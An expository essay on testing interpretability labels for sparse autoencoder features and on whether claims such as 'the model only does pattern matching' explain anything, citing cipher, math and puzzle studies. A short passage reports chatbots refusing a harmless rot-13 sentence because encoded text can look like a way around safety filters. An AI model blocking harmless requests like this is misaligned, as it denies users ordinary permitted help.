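On the usual half-and-half test, the label "the word 'stop'" scores 99.9% for a feature that fires on "stop" only after "can't" or "don't", because the random tokens in the test rarely include any other "stop". We can add some as hard negatives. The invented text of a million tokens has 1,900 uses of "stop" on which the feature doesn't fire. If the judge sees 50 of these and 50 firing tokens, the label matches all 100, and its score drops to 50%, the same as guessing.

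### Non-firing examples that resemble firing ones

One set of hard negatives usually tests a label for only one kind of breadth. Suppose someone labels the same feature "any word after 'can't' or 'don't'", and words other than "stop" follow "can't" or "don't" 4,900 times in the text. The table gives the scores of five labels, with a perfect judge, for each of three sources of the 50 non-firing examples.

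| Label | Random tokens | Other uses of "stop" | Other words after "can't" or "don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "can't" or "don't" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "stop" after "don't" | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| the word "stop" | 99.9% | 50% | 100% |
| any word after "can't" or "don't" | 99.8% | 100% | 50% |
| any text | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each of the two broad labels gets a perfect score on the hard negatives that the other fails, so whoever picks the examples needs some idea of how a label might be too broad. Hard negatives can also hide differences that show up on random tokens. When the negatives are other uses of "stop", the label "the word 'stop'" does no better than "any text", although it rules out 998 tokens in every 1,000. It is best to test labels on both hard negatives and random tokens.

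Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, chose hard negatives automatically. For each feature, they collected up to 50 passages in which it fired and 50 random passages in which it didn't. They added up to 50 passages in which it didn't fire but a feature with a similar decoder column did. For the "stop" feature, the similar feature might fire on "bus stop". One language model wrote the labels, and another judged from the label and a passage whether the feature fired. They report the results as AUROC, another name for AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

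The experiment covered 100 randomly chosen features in each of eight language models. When Qwen2.5-32B wrote the labels and Mistral Small judged, scores across the eight models ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 against random passages and from 0.64 to 0.71 against the harder passages. The average fell from 0.79 to 0.68, losing about two fifths of its margin over guessing. When Qwen and Mistral swapped roles, the average fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

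Some of this drop may not be due to poor labelling. Two features with similar decoder columns can respond to nearly the same thing. For example, one feature may respond to words about cutting except "julienned", which activates another feature instead. A more exact label for the first feature would have to name that exception. The 101 features that human experts labelled "plural nouns" would raise the same difficulty. The scores don't show how often a better short label existed.

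A feature may also have no good label. Delisle and Tan separately scored the 100 features whose removal most damaged each model's predictions. In GPT-2, with Qwen writing the labels, these features scored 0.47 against random passages and 0.41 against the harder ones, both worse than guessing. When Delisle and Tan removed one dominant direction from the activations before training the autoencoder, the score against random passages rose to 0.73. The labelling method was the same, so the low scores were mainly due to the features.

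### Searching for counterexamples

Delisle and Tan's hard negatives depend only on the feature, whereas a counterexample search starts from a particular label and looks for text that proves it wrong. For the feature that fires on cutting verbs, the search might begin with "words related to actions". This label covers "walked", but the feature doesn't fire on that word, so someone revises the label to "verbs for preparing food". The new label covers "stir", which the feature doesn't fire on either, so the next version is "verbs for cutting food". The search should also look for tokens that the feature fires on but the label leaves out.

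Lamsiyah and colleagues cite *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma and colleagues, 2025) as an example of revising labels in this way, and Meng and colleagues cite it as evidence that labels can be too broad.

Revision can go wrong, because anyone can absorb a counterexample by adding an exception. "The word 'stop', except in 'bus stop', 'full stop' and 'stop sign'" fits every example so far, but it gives a reader no reason to expect the feature to stay inactive on "stop the car". The exceptions are a list, and success on one is no evidence about the next. "'Stop' after a negation" is false of the invented feature, but it is a better revision because it leads to testable predictions about "won't stop" and "never stop". Testing either revision requires text that played no part in making it.

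Another approach is to train the labelling model on such feedback. *SAEExplainer* (2026) attributes what it describes as widespread over-generalisation to a lack of objective feedback. It trains a model to write and correct labels, using features' real activations as a reward, and reports that its labels trigger their features better than those of earlier methods. This reward should discourage broad labels, but if nothing else counts, a label that names one phrase sure to make the feature fire will receive the same reward as a complete one.

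### Agents that write their own test texts

Ordinary text may contain few useful counterexamples, but a language model can write them. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built a system of agents, which are language models that act in several steps and adjust to the results. GPT-5 plays every role. For each feature, the system works like this:

1. One agent reads the ten passages with the strongest firing and writes four candidate labels.
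2. For each candidate, an agent writes a text that should make the feature fire if the candidate is right.
3. The system runs the text through the network and records how strongly the feature fires.
4. An agent then accepts the candidate, rejects it, rewords it, or keeps it and asks for a different text.
5. When the agents have accepted or rejected every candidate, or have run out of turns, the system combines the accepted ones into a final label.

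One feature of the language model Qwen3-4B had the Neuronpedia label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The agents found that it didn't fire on "won't" or "don't", and their final label restricts it to "can't". A feature of Gemma 2 2B had a label about multithreading synchronization, which is how a program stops its parallel parts from interfering with one another. The agents found that it fired on locking commands in Python, C++ and Java, but not on a sentence about a door lock. The original label wasn't false, but it didn't rule out the feature firing on that sentence.

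Han and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia-style labels on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They measured generative accuracy, which is how reliably text written from a label makes the feature fire, and predictive accuracy, which is how well the label predicts firing on text that wasn't used to write it. Averaged over the twelve layers, their labels raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.71.

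We would expect this pattern if many of the original labels were too broad. A label such as "negative contractions" covers every passage in which the feature fires, so it predicts fairly well on a sample that contains few "won't"s. But someone who writes new text to fit the label will often pick a contraction on which the feature doesn't fire.

The test is only as hard as the texts that the agent produces. If a feature fires on half the texts that fit a broad label, the label will pass one test half the time and five independent tests about 3% of the time. But texts from one language model aren't independent. The model may keep choosing the most typical example, which is probably in the passages it has just read. None of the four decisions in step 4 requires the agents to try text that they expect won't activate the feature, although the door sentence shows that they sometimes do. The comparison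 also covers only 120 features.

*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent with a more systematic tool, which inserts tokens from the model's vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. The tool can try the whole vocabulary on one feature, so the agent doesn't have to choose examples, but the result depends on the template. For instance, no token would make the invented "stop" feature fire after "The", but "stop" would clearly do so after "don't".

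### New text that resembles the firing examples

A feature may stay inactive on a text that fits its label because the label is too broad, or because the feature fires on some cases of a kind and misses others for no evident reason. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) isolate the second reason in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by leaving the label out. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages on which a feature fires and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

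Most features tested in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B scored well on sensitivity, the share of new texts resembling a feature's examples on which the feature also fires. However, of 1,347 features whose labels had an automatic score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. People then rated 62 of the new texts on which features had failed to fire, mixed with real firing passages and unrelated texts. They rated 79% of these new texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real passages. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders.

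In early experiments, prompts that included automatic labels along with the firing passages produced new texts that were less likely to activate the feature than prompts with the passages alone. The suspected reason is that some labels were too general or imprecise.

Comparing text written from a feature's examples with text written from its label can show whether the label or the feature is at fault. If the feature fires on the first but not the second, the label is too broad. If it fires on neither, the feature is patchy, and rewording the label may not help. For the invented "stop" feature, a model that saw 15 passages with "can't stop" and "don't stop" would write more of them, and nearly all would make the feature fire. A model that saw only the label "the word 'stop'" would write about bus stops, which would not make it fire.

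The method leaves out many features because Tian and colleagues required each one to fire in at least 15 passages from two million tokens, and usually to still fire when they shortened those passages. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they drew from the large autoencoder met both conditions. The first condition excludes rare features, for which random examples are least likely to expose a broad label.

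### Labels that must predict the output

A label usually describes only the text that makes a feature fire. But an active feature also affects what the model writes next, and a label can be used to predict that effect too. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance and makes the model more likely to write about war. Neither the input topic nor the output topic describes the feature fully, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

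A label can be tested against a feature's inputs and its outputs. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should make the feature fire and five that should not. The label passes if the feature is more active, on average, on the first five. This test is easy to pass, because if the feature stays inactive on the second five, it only has to fire on one of the first five. If a feature fires on 5% of the sentences that fit a broad label, the chance that at least one of five makes it fire is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

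The output test is as follows:

1. Give the model an open-ended beginning such as "I think", and let it continue while forcing the feature to stay highly active. Repeat this with other beginnings and several strengths.
2. Do the same for two other features chosen at random.
3. Show a judge the label and the three sets of texts, and ask which set matches the label.

A label such as "words related to actions" fits all three sets, so the judge has to guess and will be right a third of the time. A broad label with some content is more likely to pass. "Food" could pick out the texts for a feature that promotes the names of cheeses, because the two random features probably have nothing to do with food. Replacing the random features with other food features would make the test harder, for the same reason that hard negatives do.

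Labels written from firing passages generally did better on the input test, while labels written from a feature's effects did better on the output test. For one group of autoencoder features in Gemma 2, 49% of labels from firing passages passed the output test, compared with 56.5% of labels written from the tokens that the feature's direction promotes. Combining both sources usually gave the best results on both tests. Labels written from effects were often more abstract, so the output test won't necessarily favour narrower wording.

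Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, make a more exact prediction without having a language model write a label. They calculate from the network's weights which tokens a feature should make more likely, and keep only features whose top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning. One such feature promotes "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". They set a feature to zero in a passage where it fires strongly and measure the change in the model's score for the predicted token. For comparison, they do the same to another feature that fires at the same position but whose promoted tokens aren't similar in this way.

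Across layers of two models, removing the chosen feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The prediction could have failed, unlike a claim that a feature "has to do with trust". But such a prediction is possible only for features that meet certain conditions, on average about a quarter of those in the Gemma 2 models. The others may still affect the output, for example by changing which earlier words the next layer attends to, but a list of promoted tokens won't describe them.

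### The same labels for a random network

All these tests check whether a label fits a feature, but not whether the network had to learn anything for it to fit. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, studied this in Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. For both, they trained autoencoders on the activations, then labelled and scored the features in the usual way. As a further control, they gave the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token, so that a word's input was different each time it appeared.

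On average, labels for the random networks' features got about the same fuzzing scores as labels for the trained networks' features, even though a random network can't write a sentence. In the largest of these models, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models.

These labels may have been precise. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's firing was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In the random networks entropy tended to be low, so many features fired on one or a few tokens, and a label like "the word 'stop'" could be exactly right for one of them. In the trained networks entropy rose from layer to layer, as it would if later features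 depended more on context. The usual scores did not reflect this difference.

If untrained networks score as well as the trained one, a high score is no evidence that the network has *learned* the concept. If someone adds that claim to the label, the added words resemble idle vocabulary in Kitcher's sense, because they put no limit on which scores we could get, just as the words "God willed that" put no limit on what Roland's redeemed patterns can derive. The resemblance is only partial, because Kitcher's test concerns the fixed words of an argument pattern, while the comparison with random networks concerns what a score is evidence for. The rest of the label is not idle, because "the word 'stop'" still excludes nearly every token.

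One can reply that the random network isn't an empty control, because it carries structure from its inputs. Heap and colleagues raise this themselves. Suppose the activations for a token are x = Dz, where z is a long list that is mostly zeros and D is a table that packs it into a shorter list. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The list z is still there, with WD in place of D, and an autoencoder may be able to recover it. Language fits this picture because any particular word is absent from most text. On this view, the labels correctly describe something simple that a random network does when it passes on information about its tokens. Real networks also have steps that aren't matrix multiplications. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks with such steps may preserve the structure or even strengthen it, but they don't claim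 to know which effect matters more.

The reply seems to explain correctly why the scores are high, but it also means that a high score can come from the text alone. A claim about learning therefore needs a comparison with a random network, and that comparison is harder to pass with some inputs than with others. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess games in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not stand out in the raw moves the way a rare word does in text.

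*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such comparisons. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. In the paper's equivalent for language models, a random network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, and an uncorrected analysis found directions in its activations that correlated with whether the review was favourable.

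The paper recommends a null comparison, in which researchers run the same analysis on a system that lacks whatever they claim to have found. To test a label, they could score the trained network and several random copies, then count how many copies do at least as well. If the trained network scores 0.85 and 6 of 19 random copies score 0.85 or more, the result is unremarkable, because a network picked at random from all 20 would be among the top seven 35% of the time. Researchers can also answer narrower questions, for example by randomising one block of layers or using a network from partway through training. For probing, a related method that trains a small classifier on activations, the paper reports that testing against random networks removes some false findings and makes others look much weaker.

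The paper nevertheless calls this a "low bar". Several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, and all of them may do better than explanations found for a random network. Causal methods have this problem too, and some can fit even random networks. For explanations that only predict, the paper proposes restricting which explanations are admissible, which is close to what Kitcher wanted from stringency. Null comparisons don't replace tests for breadth, because a trained network could beat all its random copies even if each of its labels covers too much.

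### Labels that are too narrow

The label "'stop' after 'don't'" correctly excludes every hard negative, and all text written to fit it makes the feature fire. It loses points only for the firings it misses, so it scores 70% wherever the non-firing examples come from. If the labeller and the judge saw only the strongest firings, and those all happened to be "don't stop", it would score 100%.

A method that scores labels mainly by whether text written to fit them makes the feature fire can favor labels that are too narrow. One feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a Neuronpedia label about terrestrial, land-based contexts such as habitats and planets. Han and colleagues' agents replaced it with a label describing the exact token "terrestrial", fragments of the word, and weak firing on "aquatic" when it appears in a list with "terrestrial". The new label may well be right, but if the feature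 also fired on a French word for "terrestrial", generative accuracy would not detect this, because nobody writing text to fit the new label would use French.

The label for the "can't" feature includes the phrase "occasional spillover". Someone could use that phrase to excuse any firing on "won't" or "couldn't", just as they could use "related to" to excuse a failure to fire. Even a narrow label then has no clear counterexamples, unless it specifies how much spillover to expect and where.

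To test whether a label is too narrow, we need examples of the feature firing that were chosen without the label's help. Tian and colleagues' imitation texts help because the model that writes them never sees a label. Their example is a feature that fires on "watermelon" in texts about a $600 fruit, a sorbet recipe and an eating contest. If someone had labelled it "the price of watermelons", its firing on the recipe would show that the label was too narrow. Weak firings and passages in other languages can serve the same purpose.

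Researchers sometimes label a feature dead, meaning that it never fires, because they have found no text that activates it. For some features labeled dead in autoencoders for Gemma 2, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used descriptions of how each feature affects the output to find text that did activate it.

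## "The model does pattern matching" and other claims about whole models

A simple code shows how much the claim "the model only does pattern matching" can cover. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. People on internet forums use the 13-place version, rot-13, to hide puzzle hints. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sentence "Well, if they don't come, so be it" in two ciphers. GPT-4 decoded it correctly from rot-13, but from rot-2, which moves each letter two places, it produced "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it".

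Models can also refuse. In April 2026, Sweigart gave several chatbots a harmless sentence in rot-13 (*Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, 2026). The safety filters on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 paused the chat, and when he switched to the older Sonnet 4, it replied that it was unable to respond.

### One pattern for every answer

Someone who thinks that models only match patterns can explain all three results with one argument pattern:

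1. The model matched input x to pattern p from its training text.
2. Pattern p leads to output y.
3. Therefore the model gave output y in response to x.

The pattern p is the rot-13 alphabet for the right answer, the usual run of English sentences that begin "Well, if" for the wrong answer, and a user hiding a forbidden request in code for the refusal. If GPT-4 had instead failed on rot-13 and succeeded on rot-2, p could have been a half-remembered alphabet for the failure and a general pattern for ciphers for the success. If a test has four coded sentences, and the model can get each one right, get it wrong or refuse, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible sets of results. The claim that the model does pattern matching fits all of them.

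Kitcher's 1981 requirement doesn't exclude this pattern, because the pattern's last line has fixed words and could never yield the conclusion that sparrows have feathers. A claim can be empty even if it applies to only one model.

The problem is the filling instructions for p. The common descent pattern also admits false candidates, such as the argument that bats and sparrows inherited their wings from a common ancestor, but biologists can investigate whether that ancestor had wings without first assuming that its descendants inherited them. With pattern matching, the only evidence that the model matched x to p is that it gave y, so the instruction amounts to "whatever pattern would produce the output we saw". That is no better than explaining a tide by whatever local circumstances would produce it.

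The refusal has a more useful explanation. On a help page that Sweigart quotes, Anthropic warns that its filters are sensitive to encoded text, which can resemble an attempt to get around the safety rules. If this is why the chat stopped, other encoded text should also tend to stop it, while the same sentence in plain English should not.

### "It only predicts the next token"

A language model produces text one token at a time. It gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, the system picks a token, usually a probable one, and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. So for any output, we can argue that the system produced it because the model gave its tokens high probabilities and the system usually picks probable tokens.

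This argument is better than "God willed it" in one respect, because anyone with access to the network can read off the probabilities, so we have evidence for the first premise besides the conclusion. But the argument works equally well for the right decoding, the wrong decoding and the refusal, and it doesn't explain why the model gave those tokens high probabilities.

"It only predicts the next token" can also be a claim about training, and then "only" is false of many models. McCoy and colleagues point out that developers often add a second phase of training, instruction tuning, to align a model's behaviour with people's preferences. OpenAI went further with its 2024 model o1, which it trained by reinforcement learning to solve reasoning problems. A speaker can therefore defend the claim as a description of how the model writes every output, then draw conclusions that would follow only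 if prediction had been the whole of its training.

### "It understands" and "it reasons"

Opposite claims, such as "the model understands", can be just as empty. If a model decodes the sentence, we can say it understood the cipher. If it fails, we can say it understood the cipher but slipped, and if it refuses, that it understood the request well enough to see a danger in it. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) glosses "jagged intelligence", a phrase people use for models that succeed at hard tasks and fail at easy ones, as "when it works, it works".

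The same article cites a complaint that the computer scientist Drew McDermott made in 1976. A programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to show. McDermott advised calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it carries out some part of understanding. We can do the same with claims about models. "GPT-4 decoded the sentence because it understands" is no more useful for predicting how GPT-4 will handle the next sentence than "because it G0034s", unless the speaker adds what understanding a cipher involves. The explanation "because it matches patterns" has the same problem.

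Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call this reasoning. A model that reliably decodes text by moving each letter back a given number of places should do about as well with rot-2 as with rot-13. GPT-4's results count against the claim that it was doing this.

Another testable version of "it reasons" is that a model reaches its answers through its chain of thought, the working it writes before answering. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps in this working had minimal causal impact on the answers of some open models. A group led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't get worse.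 These results count against the claim that the written steps are the reasoning, at least in the models tested, but a model might still reason in some way that its text doesn't record. The large companies don't publish the raw working of their newest models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiments on them.

### From a low-level description to a missing ability

People who say that a model only predicts tokens often add that it therefore can't reason. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this inference the redescription fallacy. A critic commits it by describing a system in simple, unflattering terms and concluding from the description alone that it lacks some mental ability.

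The argument is valid only with the added premise that nothing made up of token predictions can reason. Without that premise, the same form of argument would prove that a piano can't produce harmony, because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain can't think, because it is a collection of neurons firing. Millière and Buckner hold that the important question is whether the simple operations, suitably organised, can carry out the same processes as a mind.

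The fallacy is closely related to the emptiness of the description. "It predicts the next token" is as true when GPT-4 decodes rot-13 as when it fails on rot-2. A description that holds in both cases can't explain why the model succeeds in one and fails in the other, so we can't use it to work out which tasks are beyond the model.

Sometimes a critic can supply the missing premise for a particular task. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reviews mathematical and experimental work on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Some of this work indicates that transformers can't solve certain classes of problem on their own, but that extra memory, such as space to write down intermediate steps, can remove this limit. Such work can support the conclusion that a network can't do a particular task without writing down its steps, but "language models can't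 reason" is a much broader claim.

Good behaviour doesn't prove the opposite claim either. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that converses as well as a person because its builders have stored a sensible reply to everything anyone might ask. Most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent. Millière and Buckner suggest treating the claim that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, to be kept until evidence refutes it. The Blockhead claim is more useful than "it matches patterns", because a good answer that could not have been in the store would count against it.

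They think the evidence does refute it, since models can blend patterns from their training into new text. They also note that many empiricist philosophers have seen flexible copying of abstract patterns as a possible basis for creativity and rational decisions. If those philosophers are right, saying that a model matches patterns wouldn't rule out that it also reasons.

### Answers that are likely as English

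"It matches patterns" acquires content when someone says which patterns, and in which cases they should lead the model astray. McCoy and colleagues did this for next-word prediction. They start from a form of Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of an output given the input. It depends on how well the output accounts for the input and on how probable the output is as a piece of text. For a cipher, the output's own probability shouldn't matter, because only one sentence fits the coded message. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly won't rule out all the others. Suppose the model estimates that the coded message is nine times as likely given the correct sentence as given a similar one, but that the similar sentence is 20 times as likely to occur in English. The model will then favor the wrong sentence by 20 to 9.

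So a model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on rare ones of equal complexity. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less than the probability of the output.

To vary the probability, they took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The table gives some of the GPT-4 results.

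| Task | What they varied | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | how common the variant is | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding into rot-13 | probability of the input | 21% | 11% |

Models work on tokens, so they might have failed because they hadn't learned which letters each token contains. McCoy and colleagues checked this by having both models spell 1,000 words, and both got more than 99% right.

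The prediction rules out many possible results. In the test with four coded sentences, suppose two answers are likely and two are unlikely. The model gets more of the likely answers right than the unlikely ones in only 24 of the 81 possible sets of results, whereas "it matches patterns" fits all 81. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder for these models than others. They explicitly don't claim that the models can't solve the harder ones.

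In October 2024, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early version of o1, and reported the results in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. Its accuracy on the cipher ran from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. Both figures were higher than GPT-4's, but the gap was still wide. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), though it wrote far more reasoning for the rare version. The difference came back when the tasks got harder, for instance when every word in a list to be sorted began with "i".

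McCoy and colleagues say they would expect this from their approach. OpenAI optimised o1 for reasoning, so it should do well, but o1 probably also had a lot of training on next-word prediction, so it should remain somewhat sensitive to probability. This is a looser prediction than the one from 2023. Because the two influences have opposite effects, a wide gap, a narrow gap or no gap between likely and unlikely answers could all seem to fit, unless someone specifies the strength of each influence beforehand. A model that did better on unlikely answers would still be a counterexample.

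o1-preview appears to be the most recent model that researchers have put through these tests. In Sweigart's informal check of April 2026, GPT-5.2 Instant, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro all decoded his sentence. But he used the most familiar cipher and an ordinary English sentence, which is the easiest case on McCoy and colleagues' account. To find out whether the effect survives in 2026 models, someone would have to give them shuffled sentences and unusual shifts.

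### Word problems with the details changed

Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, tested the claim that models solve math problems by pattern matching. They used GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school word problems. If a model answers by matching a problem to similar ones from its training, changing the names and numbers should lower its accuracy, even though the steps stay the same.

They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. They also made versions with one or two extra clauses that change the calculation, and versions with an irrelevant remark. In one of the latter, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered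 185.

The researchers tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
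| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers made almost no difference to GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B, so these two models count against the prediction. Most of the others lost a few points, but a score on 100 problems is uncertain by about that much. For a model that gets 85% right, the standard error is about 3.6 points, and Phi-3-mini lost 4.3. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that these drops aren't significant under the statistical assumptions of one group of critics. They also mention another possible explanation, that some of the original problems were in the models' training data. In that case the drops would be evidence that models remember particular problems, which is a narrower claim than that they solve all problems by matching.

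The results for extra clauses are hard to interpret, because anyone who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them in longer problems. If each extra clause had the same effect, accuracy would shrink by a constant factor. Gemma 2 9B kept 86% of its accuracy after one extra clause, but only 61% of what remained after the second. Mirzadeh and colleagues say such accelerating losses fit their hypothesis. But the second clause may just have been harder. In their example, it is a discount that applies only if the bill exceeds $10. Adding clauses also did not reduce o1-preview's accuracy.

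The irrelevant remarks give much stronger evidence. All 25 models did worse when these remarks were added to the same templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed that models tend to turn any such statement into an arithmetical operation, for instance by reading "discount" as multiplication whatever the context. This claim is stringent enough that one could have used it to predict that a model would wrongly answer 185. The broader claim that models match patterns gives no reason to expect 185 rather than 190 or 102.

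Mirzadeh and colleagues go further and hypothesise that current language models aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning. The tendency to use every number doesn't establish this, since o1-preview still got the right answer 77% of the time despite the remarks. All the results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, which companies have since replaced several times.

Research two years later still found a related weakness. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that models did markedly better on standard probability exercises than on counterintuitive problems that need only elementary concepts. The paper suggests that correct answers may sometimes depend on recognising familiar wording. Models that wrote out their reasoning were generally more robust, but even strong models got worse when the prompt suggested a wrong answer. This test differs from the one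 with the kiwis, so it doesn't show whether newer models would still subtract them.

### Arithmetic by many rules of thumb

We can also give a claim about patterns some content by finding the parts of the network that do the matching. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules of thumb rather than one general method. For example, suppose that one neuron favours results between 80 and 89 and another favours results that end in 5. Given 47 + 38, the two together pick out 85, although neither performs the addition.

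In the paper, neuron 3,168 in layer 30 has two rules, one for results that match the digits 005 and one for results from 4 to 6. The three number tokens it promotes most are "5", "005" and "05", which fit both rules. The next seven, such as "948" and "891", fit neither. As with feature labels, a description may be right about a neuron's strongest effects and still leave out most of what the neuron does.

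"It uses heuristics" could itself become a catch-all claim, because someone could invent a heuristic for each right answer and a faulty one for each mistake. Tying the rules to particular neurons prevents this. If neuron 3,168 helps produce the answer 5, switching it off should do more damage to sums that come to 5 than to sums that come to 70. Rules of thumb should also produce different mistakes than a written method would. If the rule about final digits failed on 47 + 38, the model might answer 83, whereas a student who forgot to carry would get 75. The evidence is again from 2024, and a newer model that writes out its working may get sums right in another way.

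### Puzzles that grow

The best-known dispute about a whole-model claim began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked in *The Illusion of Thinking* whether reasoning models can reason in a general way or use "different forms of pattern matching". Several of the team had also worked on GSM-Symbolic. They used four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

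They compared models that think at length with closely related models that don't, pairing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek's R1 with V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. The models without extended thinking did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds got almost nothing right beyond a certain size. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write less, though they were well below the length limit. Giving them an explicit algorithm didn't help.

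Critics replied that some of these failures came from the tests. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) attributes them to output limits, automatic grading and puzzles that had no solution. If a model needs ten tokens to write down a move, 12 disks take 40,950 tokens and 13 disks take 81,910, which is over the limit. The limit alone would then explain failures at 13 disks or more, but not failures on smaller stacks. The river puzzles with more than five pairs had no solution because the boat held only three people.

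The two sides also disagree about why the models wrote less on large puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues see a limit on how far reasoning can scale. The *Comment* holds that the models had some awareness of their own length limits, in which case they may have stopped because the full list of moves wouldn't fit. Its recommendation to accept solutions in other forms would help to decide between these views, since a model that can't list 32,767 moves for 15 disks might still write a short program that does. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), three researchers at Pfizer, accept that the collapse happened but argue that the experimental setup confounds the conclusion, and they prefer to call the collapse an "agentic gap".

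The dispute was still going on in July 2026. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and that it would be interesting to revisit them. He blamed a quirk in the training of older models and said that GPT-5.5 and its successors don't have the problem. The article cites no retest, and Bubeck works for the company that sells these models, but anyone with access to them could check his claim by running the same puzzles.

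Kambhampati instead thinks that reasoning models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching, which he calls "approximate retrieval" from their training data. On his view, the Apple team found the "inference horizon", the limit of a model's training and its ability to follow steps, and newer models have pushed it further out, unevenly. This claim could be made to fit any result, because if a model solves ten disks, ten is within its horizon, and if it fails, the horizon is nearer than that. To avoid this, someone would have to work out the horizon from the training data before testing the model. His group's experiment with incorrect working is a better test of his view, because the model's performance could have collapsed but didn't.

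### Broad claims as guides to research

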